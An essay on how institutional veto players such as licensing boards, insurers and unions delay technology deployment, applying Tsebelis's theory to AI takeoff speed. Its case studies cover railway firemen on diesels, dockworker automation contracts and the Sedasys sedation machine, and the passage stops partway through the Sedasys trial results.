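# Institutional veto players as a brake on AI deployment and takeoff speed

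## Veto players, AI deployment and takeoff speed

A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change an existing rule or practice. Political scientists first used the term for presidents, parliamentary chambers and coalition parties, but other institutions hold comparable power over new technology. A medical licensing board can refuse to let software prescribe drugs. An insurer can decline to pay for an eye exam that no doctor performed, and a dockworkers' union can strike over cranes that run without operators. Refusals like these can delay or reshape AI deployment, meaning the use of AI in real work outside its developer's research.

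It is less clear whether veto players also slow the development of AI. Much of the work that improves AI systems happens inside a few companies, where the boards and insurers that govern hospitals or law offices have little say. Forecasters also disagree about how much the pace of AI development depends on the use of AI in the wider economy.

### Tsebelis's theory

George Tsebelis developed the theory of veto players in the 1990s to compare political systems that older categories kept separate. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) objected that scholars compared presidential systems with parliamentary ones, or two-party systems with multi-party ones, but had no way to handle combinations of these features. He asked instead how many actors must agree before a policy can change, and how far apart their preferences are. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis,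 2000) contrasts Greece, where parliament alone can change a law, with the United States, where the House, the Senate and the president must all agree unless two-thirds of both chambers override the president's veto.

The central concept is the "winset" of the status quo, which is the set of policies that all the veto players prefer to the one in force. If the winset is empty, the policy cannot change, and if it is small, only small changes can pass. Tsebelis calls this condition policy stability.

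Suppose policies lie on a line, where higher numbers stand for rules that allow more use of some technology. The status quo is at 0, and two veto players want 2 and 5. Each prefers policies closer to its own ideal, so the player at 2 will accept anything between 0 and 4, and the player at 5 anything between 0 and 10. Any policy between 0 and 4 can therefore pass. If a third veto player wants −1, it will accept only policies between −2 and 0, so no change can pass.

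Adding a veto player does not always make change harder. A newcomer who wants 3 would accept anything between 0 and 6, so the range stays at 0 to 4. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed", because its preferences lie between those of existing veto players. Greater distance between players can also shrink the range. If the player at 2 moves to 1, further from the player at 5, only policies between 0 and 2 remain. The order of moves determines where in the range the result falls. With the players at 2 and 5, a take-it-or-leave-it offer from the player at 5 would be just short of 4, while one from the player at 2 would be 2. Whoever drafts the rule can therefore decide the form in which a technology is deployed, even when every veto player has agreed to allow it.

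Most real veto players are groups that vote, and their voting rules matter too. In the European Union, governments long decided by unanimity, which gave each of them a veto. The Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting, and the member states passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. In the United States Senate, by contrast, a minority can block a bill by prolonging debate, so a significant bill needs 60 votes out of 100 and almost always some support from both parties.

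The political scientist David Mayhew counted significant American laws and found no fewer of them when different parties held the presidency and Congress, which seemed to contradict the theory. Tsebelis replied that the Senate's 60-vote rule forces the parties to agree at all times, so government is in effect always divided. The reply is reasonable, but it shows how much such explanations depend on counting the vetoes correctly. Tsebelis counted only presidents, chambers and parties, and left out courts and influential individuals because not every democracy has them in that role. Anyone who extends the idea to insurers, unions and professional bodies has to show in each case that the body could have stopped the change.

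### Veto points, formal and practical

Doctors have a reputation for blocking health reforms, even though medical associations have no constitutional role. Immergut (1990) tested that reputation in *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results* by comparing Switzerland, France and Sweden. In 1929 all three governments only subsidised voluntary health insurance. In each country, politicians later proposed national health insurance and limits on doctors' fees, and leading private practitioners objected. By 1970 Switzerland still had no national health insurance, while France had national insurance and fee controls. Sweden had both, and had also put its hospital doctors on salary and ended their right to practise privately.

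Immergut attributes these results to differences in the countries' veto points, the stages in a procedure at which somebody can use a veto. The strength of the profession does not explain them. Swedish doctors were the scarcest of the three, with 1,120 inhabitants per doctor in 1959 compared with 710 in Switzerland, and more than nine in ten belonged to a single association by 1970, yet they lost the most.

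In Switzerland, opponents of a 1949 law on tuberculosis, which included compulsory insurance for people on low incomes, defeated it in a referendum, although one chamber of parliament had passed it unanimously and the other with only three votes against. Swiss governments afterwards trimmed their health bills to avoid another vote. The ability to threaten a referendum mattered more than professional standing. The country's chiropractors, whom the medical association did not recognise, gathered nearly 400,000 signatures for a petition and won insurance coverage on the same terms as physicians.

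Under the Fourth Republic, French doctors relied on parliament to block reforms. Doctors sat in parliament for several of the parties that every coalition needed, and no party dared to introduce a bill against them. The constitution of 1958 allowed the government to legislate by decree, and within two years the government had imposed the fee controls and hospital reforms that doctors had prevented. In Sweden, a stable majority in parliament confirmed whatever the government decided, so doctors had a chance to influence policy only in 1948, when the governing party feared losing an election.

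A formal veto is one that the law gives to a body such as a legislature, an electorate or a licensing board. A practical veto comes from control over something else a project needs, usually money or labour. Insurers and public programmes cannot outlaw a medical device, but they decide whether and how much to pay for its use, and few clinics will use one at a loss. Professionals can influence such decisions without making them. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026) describes health providers as "partial gatekeepers", because their expertise gives them a role in decisions on coverage, payment and regulation.

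Governments can also use practical vetoes. When the White House intervened over the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, it had no specific authority to block a deployment, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request. The government had leverage because the company did not want to worsen an already poor relationship.

Practical vetoes may be weaker than they look. Immergut found that doctors' political victories were never linked to strikes. Swedish doctors did win higher fees by striking, but each time the government followed with a measure that reduced their market power. France's 1960 fee controls let individual doctors sign contracts that gave their patients better reimbursement. The French medical association launched an administrative strike to block the reform, but doctors who stood to gain from the contracts could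 bypass its leadership, and the strike collapsed within a few months.

Formal vetoes can be circumvented as well. In the 1980s the French president François Mitterrand refused to sign ordinances that the right-wing majority wanted. The majority then passed the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, over which, as Tsebelis notes, the president had no veto. Similarly, a technology can have a bypass, meaning a route to users that does not require the veto player's consent. For example, a patient can pay cash for a test that the insurer will not cover.

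### The legal default

A veto preserves whatever holds if nobody acts. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) notes that "default outcome" would be more exact than "status quo", although the two usually coincide. He also observes that having many veto players does not push policy in any particular direction. It keeps budget deficits high in Italy, which is used to high deficits, and low in Switzerland, which is used to low ones.

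How vetoes affect a technology depends on what the law provides when no board, payer or legislature has decided anything. If the law forbids a use unless somebody approves it, vetoes protect the ban, because an opponent can block the developer at any stage. They protect the technology when its use is legal unless somebody bans it. Opponents then need a majority in each chamber and a signature, and a single committee friendly to the technology can be enough to stop them.

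On the line of policies, the same three veto players can keep either a strict rule or a permissive one, depending on the default. In this example they want policies at −1, 2 and 5, where higher numbers are more permissive. If the default is 0, the player who wants −1 can block the looser rule that the other two want. If the default is 5, the player who wants 5 will refuse every change.

One product can face several defaults at once. A regulator may have cleared a diagnostic program for sale while the insurer, by default, still pays nothing for it. Occupational licensing adds another default by reserving certain work for licence holders. It tends to affect autonomous AI, which completes a service without a professional's review, more than assistive AI, which helps a professional who still does, signs and bills for the work. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats the licensing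 rules of medicine, law and accounting as a compliance risk that raises the effective cost of replacing people with AI. This works for rules that a company can satisfy by spending more, but it fits an outright prohibition poorly, since a hospital still may not use an unlicensed system even if it would save millions.

Vetoes are not good or bad in themselves. People who like the existing rule will welcome stability, and those who dislike it will want a system that can change quickly. Tsebelis calls this a tautology and says he is surprised how often people ignore it.

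### Why incumbents resist

Veto points explain when a group can block a change, but not why a small profession so often defeats a much larger public. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that small groups organise more easily than large ones. A thousand specialists who may each lose a large part of their income will pay for a lobbyist, but a million patients who would each save a few dollars will not. *Occupational Licensing* (Stangler 2012) applies the argument to the United States, where the share of workers who need a licence rose from about 5 percent in the 1950s to nearly a third. In most cases, members of the occupations had asked for the rules.

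Stangler also gives the case for licensing, which is that it keeps out poorly trained practitioners and gives customers some assurance of competence. Hardly anyone would choose an unlicensed surgeon. But Stangler finds the evidence for these benefits weak. Researchers have found little sign that stricter entry rules raise quality, and customers pay higher prices.

In *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that resistance to new technology occurs mostly outside the market. It comes from people whose assets, including skills, are threatened by a new technique. Workers whose training has lost its value cannot restore that value by undercutting a machine, but a law or a work rule may protect it. Mokyr also includes intellectuals who have no money at stake but oppose new technology on principle.

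In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson doubt that lost income is enough to explain successful resistance. They point out that purely economic losers have seldom stopped a major change. The Luddites, skilled weavers who lost their work to machines, failed. A group strong enough to block an invention should also be strong enough to allow it and tax the proceeds, which would often pay better. The danger for such a group is losing the power to tax.

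Their model has a monopolist who controls the government and faces a rival with better technology. Let *q* be the chance that the monopolist stays in power if it blocks the rival and *p* the chance if it does not. *T* is what it can collect from citizens while in power, Π its profit from the old technology, *R* the tax it could raise from the rival, and *C* the cost of blocking. The monopolist blocks when

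(*q* − *p*)*T* + Π − *pR* > *C*.

If the monopolist is certain to keep power either way, *q* and *p* both equal 1 and the first term disappears. A rival with sufficiently better technology will then yield more in tax than the old business earned in profit, so the monopolist has no reason to block it. The monopolist benefits from blocking when *p* is low, meaning that it is likely to lose power if the new technology is adopted.

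Acemoglu and Robinson interpret the spread of railways in terms of elites' fear of losing political power. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 kilometres of track and Germany 5,856, against 1,357 in the Habsburg empire and 501 in Russia. Landowners stood to lose economically in all four, but in Britain and Germany they expected to keep their political position and did not resist. The Russian and Habsburg elites saw industry as a threat to their rule. Acemoglu and Robinson describe as speculative their account of why these elites felt more threatened.

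The argument concerns whole economies, but a profession needs much less power than a ruling class. It only needs power over the one board or committee that governs its work. The reasoning about compensation still applies at this scale. When a machine replaces a union's members, the union also loses dues, votes and the ability to strike, so a promise to share the gains later is worth little unless the union can secure it before the machine arrives.

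Incumbents do not always oppose a technology from the start. Fooken and colleagues build on work that traces resistance to threatened power or income, including a cross-country study by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn. They add that the same group may gain from a technology at first and lose from it later. In their model, doctors profit while AI saves them time on work they still bill for, and turn against it once it replaces enough of that work. A profession with money at stake can still be right about the danger, and Fooken and colleagues also list explanations for resistance that have nothing to do with income. AI may perform unevenly from one hospital to another, and liability law tends to favour doctors who follow the standard of care over those who follow a machine's recommendation.

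### Takeoff speed and the AI research loop

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. One can measure it by the time between systems that match skilled people at most intellectual work and systems that far surpass them, or by how sharply economic output accelerates as AI takes over more work.

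The two measures can differ because a capability has no effect on output until somebody uses it. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a model of rapid AI adoption and its economic effects, defines the share of tasks that firms have automated as *d* × *s*, where *s* is the share that AI could technically do and *d* is the fraction of those tasks that firms have handed over. Suppose that *s* rises from 20 to 60 percent in two years while *d* rises from 10 to 20 percent. The automated share then grows from 2 to 12 percent of all tasks. If vetoes hold *d* at 10 percent, the same technical progress raises the automated share to only 6 percent.

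In the paper, *d* follows a smooth S-shaped curve, and slow adoption gives institutions time to adjust to the displacement of workers. A veto would make the path less smooth, because it can hold AI adoption for a particular task at zero for years, until a board or legislature relents and adoption jumps.

Progress in capabilities comes instead from the AI research loop, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. A model writes code, runs experiments and helps interpret the results. Researchers use what they learn to train a stronger model, which does more of the work in the next round. None of these steps involves a patient, a passenger or a client in court, so the institutions that protect those people have no obvious role in the loop.

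In *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, Leicht separates the politics of building advanced AI from the politics of spreading it through an economy. He expects the spread to be opposed by incumbents who are richer, more numerous and more visible than the dockworkers who have fought automation in American ports. But building AI needs political support too, including permits for data centres and their power supply. Developers also need money to buy chips, and part of it comes from customers or from investors who expect customers. So a refusal to accept AI in a clinic or a state legislature might also affect the laboratories that build it.

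It is unclear how much vetoes on deployment would slow AI development. If developers can sustain the research loop with the money and computing power they already have, a licensing board that keeps AI out of clinics delays its benefits and harms there but barely slows the growth of capabilities. If the loop depends on revenue from wide deployment, similar refusals across many occupations could slow transformative AI itself.

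## Railways and docks: unions that bargained over machines

A union has a strong practical veto when employers cannot easily replace its members and a strike would cost far more than the point in dispute. American railway and dock unions have had this power for much of the past century. They have used it to delay the savings that a machine makes possible, to get paid for accepting the machine, and sometimes to keep it out altogether. These outcomes slow a technology's spread by very different amounts. If an employer buys out a union's objections early, the machines may arrive with little delay.

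### Firemen on diesel locomotives

The fireman on a steam locomotive shovelled coal and tended the fire. Diesel engines, which appeared on American railways in the late 1920s, have no fire to tend. But from 1933 the Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen negotiated agreements with individual railways to keep its members in the cab. In 1937 nearly all the country's railways signed the National Diesel Agreement, which put a fireman on practically every diesel. The federal appeals court in Washington traced this history in *Bhd. of R.R. Trainmen v. The Akron & Barberton Belt R.R. Co.* (1968), a case about the same rules.

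The agreement did not stop the railways from replacing steam with diesel, which they had finished doing by about 1959, but they still had to employ the firemen. In 1956 they asked for the right to decide when a diesel needed a fireman, then dropped the proposal and accepted a three-year moratorium. They tried again in November 1959. The Harvard Crimson (1963) put the cost of firemen and other unneeded workers at $600 million a year.

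President Eisenhower appointed a 15-member commission drawn equally from the railways, the unions and the public. It sat for 13 months and held 96 days of public hearings. In February 1962 it recommended phasing out more than 40,000 firemen on freight and yard engines, according to Time's *Railroads*. The commission would have kept firemen on high-speed passenger trains, and it wanted the railways to pay dismissed men up to 60 percent of their wages for three years. The railways reluctantly accepted the report, but the unions did not.

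The Railway Labor Act gave the unions time by keeping the old rules in force during a dispute. Neither side may strike or impose new rules until both have gone through negotiation, mediation and, in serious cases, an inquiry by an emergency board that the president appoints. Emergency Board No. 154's *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (1963) warned that a national strike would stop traffic on 92 percent of the country's railway mileage. After the board's inquiry, President Kennedy offered Arthur Goldberg, a Supreme Court justice, as arbitrator, but the unions refused.

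In August 1963 Congress sent the question to binding arbitration, the first time it had done so to prevent a national rail strike. The threat of a shutdown had protected the firemen for years, but it also gave Congress a reason to override them. A smaller strike might not have given Congress that reason, but it would also have put less pressure on the railways. The Florida East Coast Railway, where other unions walked out in January 1963, resumed limited service that autumn with replacements and employees who had not joined the strike.

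The arbitrators issued their award in November 1963, and the National Mediation Board (1964) summarised its terms. Each railway listed the freight and yard crews that it thought could work without a fireman. The union could then choose up to 10 percent of the crews on each list to keep their firemen. The railway could eliminate the other firemen's posts on the list, subject to protections for the men who held them. A yard engine could run without a fireman only if it had a dead-man control, which stops the locomotive if the driver becomes incapacitated.

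The unions challenged the law and the award in court and lost. The award took effect for firemen in May 1964, four and a half years after the railways asked for the change and 27 years after the National Diesel Agreement.

Firemen with more than ten years of active service kept a job until they retired or resigned. Those with at least two years were guaranteed comparable work, and newer firemen received severance pay. According to the D.C. Circuit, the railways cut 18,000 firemen, paid about $36 million in separation benefits and found comparable jobs for 1,200 men. The separation payments averaged $2,000 for each post eliminated. According to figures recorded by Emergency Board No. 177 (1970), the industry saved more than $1 billion over the next six years.

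The award lasted only two years. The union expected the old rules to return in 1966, but the D.C. Circuit ruled that they did not. It held that, under the Railway Labor Act, the work rules in force when an award expires remain in force until the parties change them by the Act's procedures. As a result, the union needed the railway's consent to bring back a fireman, whereas before the award a railway had needed the union's consent to remove one. But the court also found that the railways had broken the law by refusing to discuss the union's proposals for new rules.

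### Was the fireman needed for safety?

Firemen watched the left side of the track, relayed signals to the engineer, and found and fixed mechanical faults. Critics called their jobs featherbedding, meaning the employment of more people than the work requires. But Emergency Board No. 154 noted that the railways accepted that most of these duties were necessary and argued that other employees could do them.

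On a freight train the head brakeman usually also rode in the cab, so the dispute was over a third person. The railways were willing to keep the fireman on passenger trains, where the cab held only two people. The union's case for a second person applied most directly to yard engines, where removing the fireman could leave the engineer alone, so the arbitrators required a dead-man control there. They found no evidence that firemen were paid to do nothing, but concluded that firemen were not essential enough to safety to justify requiring one on every freight and yard diesel.

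Emergency Board No. 154 thought nobody could settle the safety question in general terms. It proposed letting railways leave a fireman's post vacant. A union that objected would have to show why that particular job was dangerous or too burdensome without a fireman, and the post would stay empty during the dispute. The arbitrators' 10 percent rule dealt with the same difficulty more simply. The union could select crews as exceptions without proving anything about them, but it could not select every crew.

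By 1970 the firemen's union had become part of the United Transportation Union, which asked for the 18,000 lost firemen's jobs back. It presented statistical analyses linking a rise in accident rates to the cuts, and medical testimony about the stress on engineers who worked without a fireman. It also argued that the railways were running short of engineers because they had usually recruited them from among the firemen. The railways replied that changes in the accident figures had little or nothing to do with firemen.

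Emergency Board No. 177 sided with the railways. It found the new evidence too weak to overturn the view of earlier boards, whose neutral members had all concluded that freight and yard diesels needed firemen only in rare conditions. The board found that the union had failed to prove the danger, but did not rule it out. It was more persuaded by the union's worry about training, and recommended a programme to prepare employees for promotion to engineer or conductor.

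Cost also counted against the union. The railways estimated that restoring the 18,000 posts would have added $233 million to the $179 million they already spent on firemen in 1969. The total would have equalled about two-thirds of the industry's net operating income that year.

About 20,000 firemen remained in 1970. The board recommended that they keep their jobs and that the railways hire no more. It also endorsed a new position the parties had worked out in mediation, which combined the work of firemen and brakemen. This was possible because the firemen's brotherhood had merged with three other unions, including the brakemen's, at the start of 1969 to form the United Transportation Union. In Tsebelis's terms, several veto players had become one, and the new union could trade one group of its members' jobs for another's.

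Those talks had broken down because the railways wanted the deal to cover portable radios, a separate technology. The board advised the parties to handle radios separately to avoid losing an agreement on firemen. It also asked the union to stop opposing the repeal of state "full-crew" laws, which required certain crew members regardless of the union contract. While those laws stood, a railway might still have to employ the men after settling with the union.

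The number of firemen fell slowly. In 1985, 48 years after the National Diesel Agreement, a panel appointed by President Reagan recommended eliminating the last 5,000 or so jobs by attrition (Los Angeles Times, *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*). The union still maintained that engineers needed a fireman to make running repairs, keep watch and take over in an emergency.

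The firemen's veto delayed the labour savings from diesels for decades but did not prevent their use. A rule that lets hospitals use AI but requires a clinician beside it could similarly allow the technology to spread while delaying much of the expected saving.

### The West Coast agreement of 1960

Dockworkers on the Pacific coast had won many rules that limited how fast employers could move cargo. A sling, the bundle that a crane lifts into the ship, could hold no more than 2,100 pounds. Workers sometimes had to take goods off the pallets they arrived on and put them back on before loading. Eight men customarily worked in the hold at each hatch, whether or not the work required that many.

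The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), led by Harry Bridges, decided to sell these rules. According to *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling 1979), union leaders saw that trucks and railways were taking coastal cargo from ships, so the rules were reducing their members' work. They also feared that the government would step in and impose a worse settlement. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* adds that Bridges and his colleagues thought they could resist new methods for only so long before a showdown.

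The two sides signed the deal in October 1960 (ILWU Local 19, *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*, 1960). Employers gained the right to change working methods, use labour-saving devices and stop hiring unnecessary men. The minimum crew in the hold fell to four, with extra workers for cargo that had to be moved by hand. The old limits on sling loads remained only where the work had not changed.

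In return, the employers' Pacific Maritime Association agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that it would run jointly with the union. Another $1.5 million from an earlier deal brought the total to $29 million. Of each year's $5 million, $3 million was for early retirement, disability and death benefits and similar payments, and $2 million for guaranteed earnings. If mechanisation, rather than a recession, cut the available work below an agreed number of hours a week, the fund would make up the difference in pay.

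The guarantee covered only men already fully registered as longshoremen or clerks. Younger people who might later have joined the trade received nothing for the jobs that would disappear. They had no vote in the union, so nobody had a reason to withhold consent on their behalf. Employers' risk was also limited, because benefits would shrink if the fund ran short.

The parties also changed the rules for disputes. If an employer and the union disagreed about how many workers a new method required, the employer could use its own number until an arbitrator decided. An unauthorised stoppage could cost the fund up to $13,650 a day, roughly one day's share of the annual contribution. Workers could still refuse to continue if they faced a real hazard, but the union promised that "health and safety will not be used as a gimmick". Employers could not raise an individual's workload to an onerous level.

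Keesling measured cargo in weighted tons, counting general cargo in full and dry bulk at one-fifth of its tonnage.

| Pacific coast ports | 1960 | 1966 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo (million weighted tons) | 19.9 | 31.2 | 56.5 |
| Longshore hours (million) | 23.8 | 26.7 | 12.0 |
| Tons per hour | 0.84 | 1.17 | 4.70 |
| Labour cost per hour | $4.13 | $5.89 | $15.53 |
| Labour cost per ton | $4.94 | $5.02 | $3.31 |

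Productivity rose by 40 percent during the first agreement, but cargo grew even faster, so total work hours increased. Average hours never fell below the guaranteed 35 a week. The fund ended the period with a $13 million surplus, which the parties shared among 8,726 longshoremen.

The large loss of work came later, between 1966 and 1977, when output per hour quadrupled and hours worked fell by more than half. Consumer prices roughly doubled between 1960 and 1977, so labour cost per ton fell by about two-thirds in real terms.

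The agreement explains only part of this. Containers and the ships and cranes built for them transformed ports in many countries, including ports where employers had made no such bargain. Keesling also credits more stable employment and new investment, and warns that tonnage figures measure productivity imperfectly because the mix of cargo changed. The early gains are easier to attribute. The economist Paul Hartman, whose estimates Keesling cites, found that productivity had risen by about 32 percent by 1964 and attributed most of the rise to the end of restrictive work rules.

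The union secured its share before the machines arrived, but the employers gained far more than the $29 million they paid. One estimate that Keesling cites puts their net gain by 1966 at $120 million, and FoundSF puts the industry's savings at about $200 million.

The ILWU had held a veto over mechanisation, but it soon pressed employers to mechanise faster, because its members had already been promised a share of the benefits and were still lifting the cargo. According to Air Freight News, the union complained that employers were raising output by working men harder. In 1963 it demanded that employers supply forklifts and other equipment.

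Labor peace ended after containers began to reduce the work. The 1966 contract provided another $34.5 million, including payments of $13,000 to older men who retired, but dropped the earnings guarantee. In 1971 the union struck over the handling of containers, guaranteed work, wages and the employers' right to keep skilled men in steady jobs. President Nixon obtained an 80-day injunction under the Taft–Hartley Act, which allows a president to ask a court to suspend a strike that threatens the national interest. The men walked out again when the injunction ended, striking for 134 days in all. They won a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week and a charge of one dollar a ton on certain containers packed or unpacked near the ports.

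The need for union consent delayed mechanisation very little after 1960, though earlier work rules had held it back for years. The union mainly won compensation and did not block any major type of machine. Employers still have considerable freedom to automate. The Pacific Maritime Association (2019), which represents them, wrote in a letter about a Los Angeles terminal that its more recent contracts with the union have allowed automation.

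### The East and Gulf Coast contract

On the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, another union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), also took money for accepting containers. In November 1960 an arbitration board in New York ordered employers to pay between 35 cents and one dollar a ton on containers that other workers had packed or unpacked away from the pier. The highest rate applied to ships with the most space for containers. These "container royalties" have grown to include further charges, and employers still pay them under the *Master Contract* of the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents shipping lines, terminal operators and port associations. Unlike the West Coast fund, which was a fixed sum for a fixed period, the ILA's royalties have given dockworkers a payment on each ton for more than 60 years.

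The ILA has been less willing to sell its consent to automation. According to S&P Global (2023), its previous contract prohibited fully automated terminals and equipment, and allowed partial automation only with protections for workers. In 2023 its president, Harold Daggett, showed members a video about automated vehicles at a Los Angeles terminal. The video blamed automation there and at neighbouring terminals for the loss of some 600 dockworkers' jobs. During the negotiations that followed, California Insider's *Automation Could Make or Break New US Port Strike Agreement* quoted his demand for tighter language so that "no automation means no automation".

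About 45,000 dockworkers went on strike for three days in October 2024. They returned to work after employers offered a 62 percent raise over six years, which would take the top hourly rate from $39 to $63. Fortune (2025) reported that the offer depended on a deal over automation by 15 January 2025. The employers had conceded most of the money before settling the harder issue of automation, and the union could strike again if it disliked the terms.

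Politicians of both parties helped the union. President Biden declined to use the Taft–Hartley Act, although Nixon had used it against dockworkers in 1971. In December, President-elect Donald Trump publicly backed the ILA's opposition to automation. An agreement was also a priority for the White House, according to Maritime Professional's *U.S. Dockworkers Ratify New Six-year Contract*. Employers had little reason to expect that a longer strike would bring the government to their side.

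*East and Gulf Coast Ports Avoid Chaos* (Schuler 2025) reports that the parties reached a deal in January and that nearly 99 percent of voting members approved it in February. The contract covers 24,000 container workers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*, and runs until 30 September 2030.

Leicht treats the outcome as the end of hopes for port automation in the United States. He notes that a small group of workers prevailed despite the potential gains and the example of automated ports in rival countries. The contract only partly supports this view, because it bars some machines, delays others and allows some if employers keep people at the controls.

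Employers may not build fully automated terminals or use fully automated container-handling equipment during the contract, so the union has an outright veto until 2030. The parties define "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction". They also agreed to exclude remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which move containers between a ship and the quay.

Most other new technology goes through a procedure with a time limit. The employer must notify a joint committee and the affected local unions before it buys the equipment, and the notice must describe the proposed staffing and the effects on safety and productivity. Local negotiators have 120 days to reach agreement. If they fail, the joint committee has 30 days, and an unresolved dispute then goes to arbitration within another 30. The arbitrator must decide within 30 days after the hearings end. A dispute over a machine would take about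 seven months, plus the hearings, unless both sides agree to extend a deadline.

The union can delay such a machine but cannot block it alone, because the arbitrator's decision is binding. Even so, the ILA's contract favours the union more during a dispute than the 1960 West Coast agreement did. Under that agreement an employer could use its own staffing numbers during arbitration, whereas under the ILA's contract it must wait to use the machine, apart from a short demonstration. Supply Chain Dive quoted Dennis Daggett, another ILA leader, emphasising that employers must consult the union before buying anything.

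Employers also gained the right to install more rail-mounted and rubber-tired gantry cranes, which stack containers closely in the yard, and to operate them remotely. But a union operator must control both the vertical and the horizontal movement of the cargo. When a terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time, it needs at least one operator for each machine. Fortune's source described the compromise as more room for new technology in exchange for new hiring.

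This staffing rule may cost employers more than the ban on full automation. Remote control saves labour mainly when one person can supervise several cranes and intervene only when something goes wrong. With one operator per crane, the terminal can fit more containers onto its land but saves little on wages. The operator resembles the fireman kept on diesel locomotives, but still has a definite task.

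If an independent audit finds that a terminal has introduced technology in breach of these terms, the terminal must pay $10,000 a day into a local royalty fund. If it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour.

The automation terms remain in force in December 2026, with almost four years to run. The main scheduled change this year was an October pay rise, which took USMX's top hourly rate to $54 and its starting rate to $30. Political criticism has continued, with Peter Suderman arguing in Reason in July 2026 that Democrats' deference to unions obstructs their promise to make life more affordable. He described unions as roadblocks to technologies that save time, money and lives. Whether that is true of port automation depends on how well the automated terminals work.

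### Are automated terminals more productive?

Productivity at a port can mean moving more containers per hour, storing more of them per acre, or using fewer hours of labour for each one. An investment can improve one of these and worsen another.

The Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* argues that automated equipment raises productivity and efficiency at West Coast terminals and adds capacity at those with no room to expand. The association represents the employers who want to install the equipment, so its claims need independent support.

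Broader evidence gives them only limited support. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, concluded in *Container Port Automation* (2021) that automated ports are generally no more productive than conventional ones. *The Future of Automated Ports* (2018), by the consulting firm McKinsey, drew partly on a survey of people in the industry. It reported that operating costs at automated terminals were 15 to 35 percent lower, but productivity was also 7 to 15 percent lower. Better software may have improved performance since these reports were published.

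Comparisons between ports are also hard to interpret. Operators tend to automate where wages are high or land is scarce, and these conditions themselves affect performance. A new terminal may do badly in its first years while its staff fix faults, then improve. The West Coast record after 1960 does not settle the matter either, because the change from handling loose cargo to using cranes and containers was much larger than taking the driver out of an existing crane.

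In an appendix to their contract, the ILA and the employers claim that skilled operators using cameras, sensors and systems that stop loads from swinging can match the precision of automation, even where containers stand two inches apart. The text was agreed as part of a bargain and gives no measurements of speed or cost, but it suggests that a terminal can have dense stacks without giving up human control.

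On this evidence, the ban on full automation probably slows the ports only a little. Its larger effect is likely to be on what employers pay for work that machines could do, which will grow as the top hourly rate rises from $39 in 2024 to $63 in the contract's final year. The raise that persuaded dockworkers to return to work has therefore made automation more attractive to their employers, and the ban more valuable to the union when they negotiate again in 2030.

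## Sedasys: a sedation machine and the anesthesiologists

Unlike the dockworkers, anesthesiologists in the United States have no contract that lets them refuse a machine, but a sentence on the label of propofol, a powerful sedative, gives them much of their control over the drug. The sentence reserves propofol for people who have trained in general anesthesia and are not carrying out the procedure themselves, according to the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *ASA testifies before FDA on safe use of propofol* (2005). In 2005 the American College of Gastroenterology petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, to remove the sentence. The anesthesiologists' society testified at the hearing, and the sentence stayed on the label.

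Gastroenterologists wanted propofol for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They can have a nurse sedate the patient with midazolam, an older drug, and an opioid such as fentanyl. Propofol works faster and leaves patients clear-headed sooner, but too much can make them unconscious and stop their breathing. Propofol's label does not bind doctors as a licensing law would, but *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2017) lists it among the reasons American nurses seldom give the drug, along with insurance regulations, hospital rules and legal risk.

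Johnson & Johnson began work in 2000 on Sedasys, a machine meant to let a gastroenterologist's own team use propofol safely. The FDA approved it in 2013, and the company abandoned it less than three years later. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) presents the withdrawal as a contest that the humans won, although it gives poor sales as the reason. The anesthesiologists' share of responsibility for the poor sales is harder to establish.

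### How the machine worked

The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes Sedasys as an infusion pump joined to monitors that tracked blood oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. The doctor and nurse entered a dose rate, and the machine calculated a starting dose for the patient's weight. It delivered this dose over three minutes, then continued at the chosen rate. Every few minutes a recorded voice and a vibration prompted the patient to squeeze a handset, and a slow response blocked any increase in the dose.

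When the patient's blood oxygen fell to 92 percent, the machine suspended the drug, then resumed it at a lower rate once the patient recovered. After a deeper fall or a long pause in breathing, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it. Only the clinicians could raise the dose, and they had to wait three minutes between increases. Sedasys therefore moved the anesthesiologist's work partly to software and partly to a doctor and nurse, who still decided how deeply to sedate the patient.

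### The trial and the rejection

Ethicon Endo-Surgery, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that developed Sedasys, tested it in a 2007 trial of 1,000 adults at eight sites. The patients were having a colonoscopy or an upper endoscopy, in which the camera goes down the throat. Researchers randomly assigned them to sedation with the machine or with the usual midazolam and opioid. In both groups, a nurse without training in general anesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction.

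The main outcome was a score that combined how far a patient's blood oxygen fell below 90 percent with how long it stayed below that level. A patient at 85 percent for 20 seconds, for example, would score 5 × 20 = 100.

| Outcome | Sedasys | Midazolam and opioid |
|---|---|---|
| Average low-oxygen score, colonoscopy | 17.8 | 98.8 |
| Average low-oxygen score, upper endoscopy | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Minutes to recover, colonoscopy | 2.7 | 6.3 |
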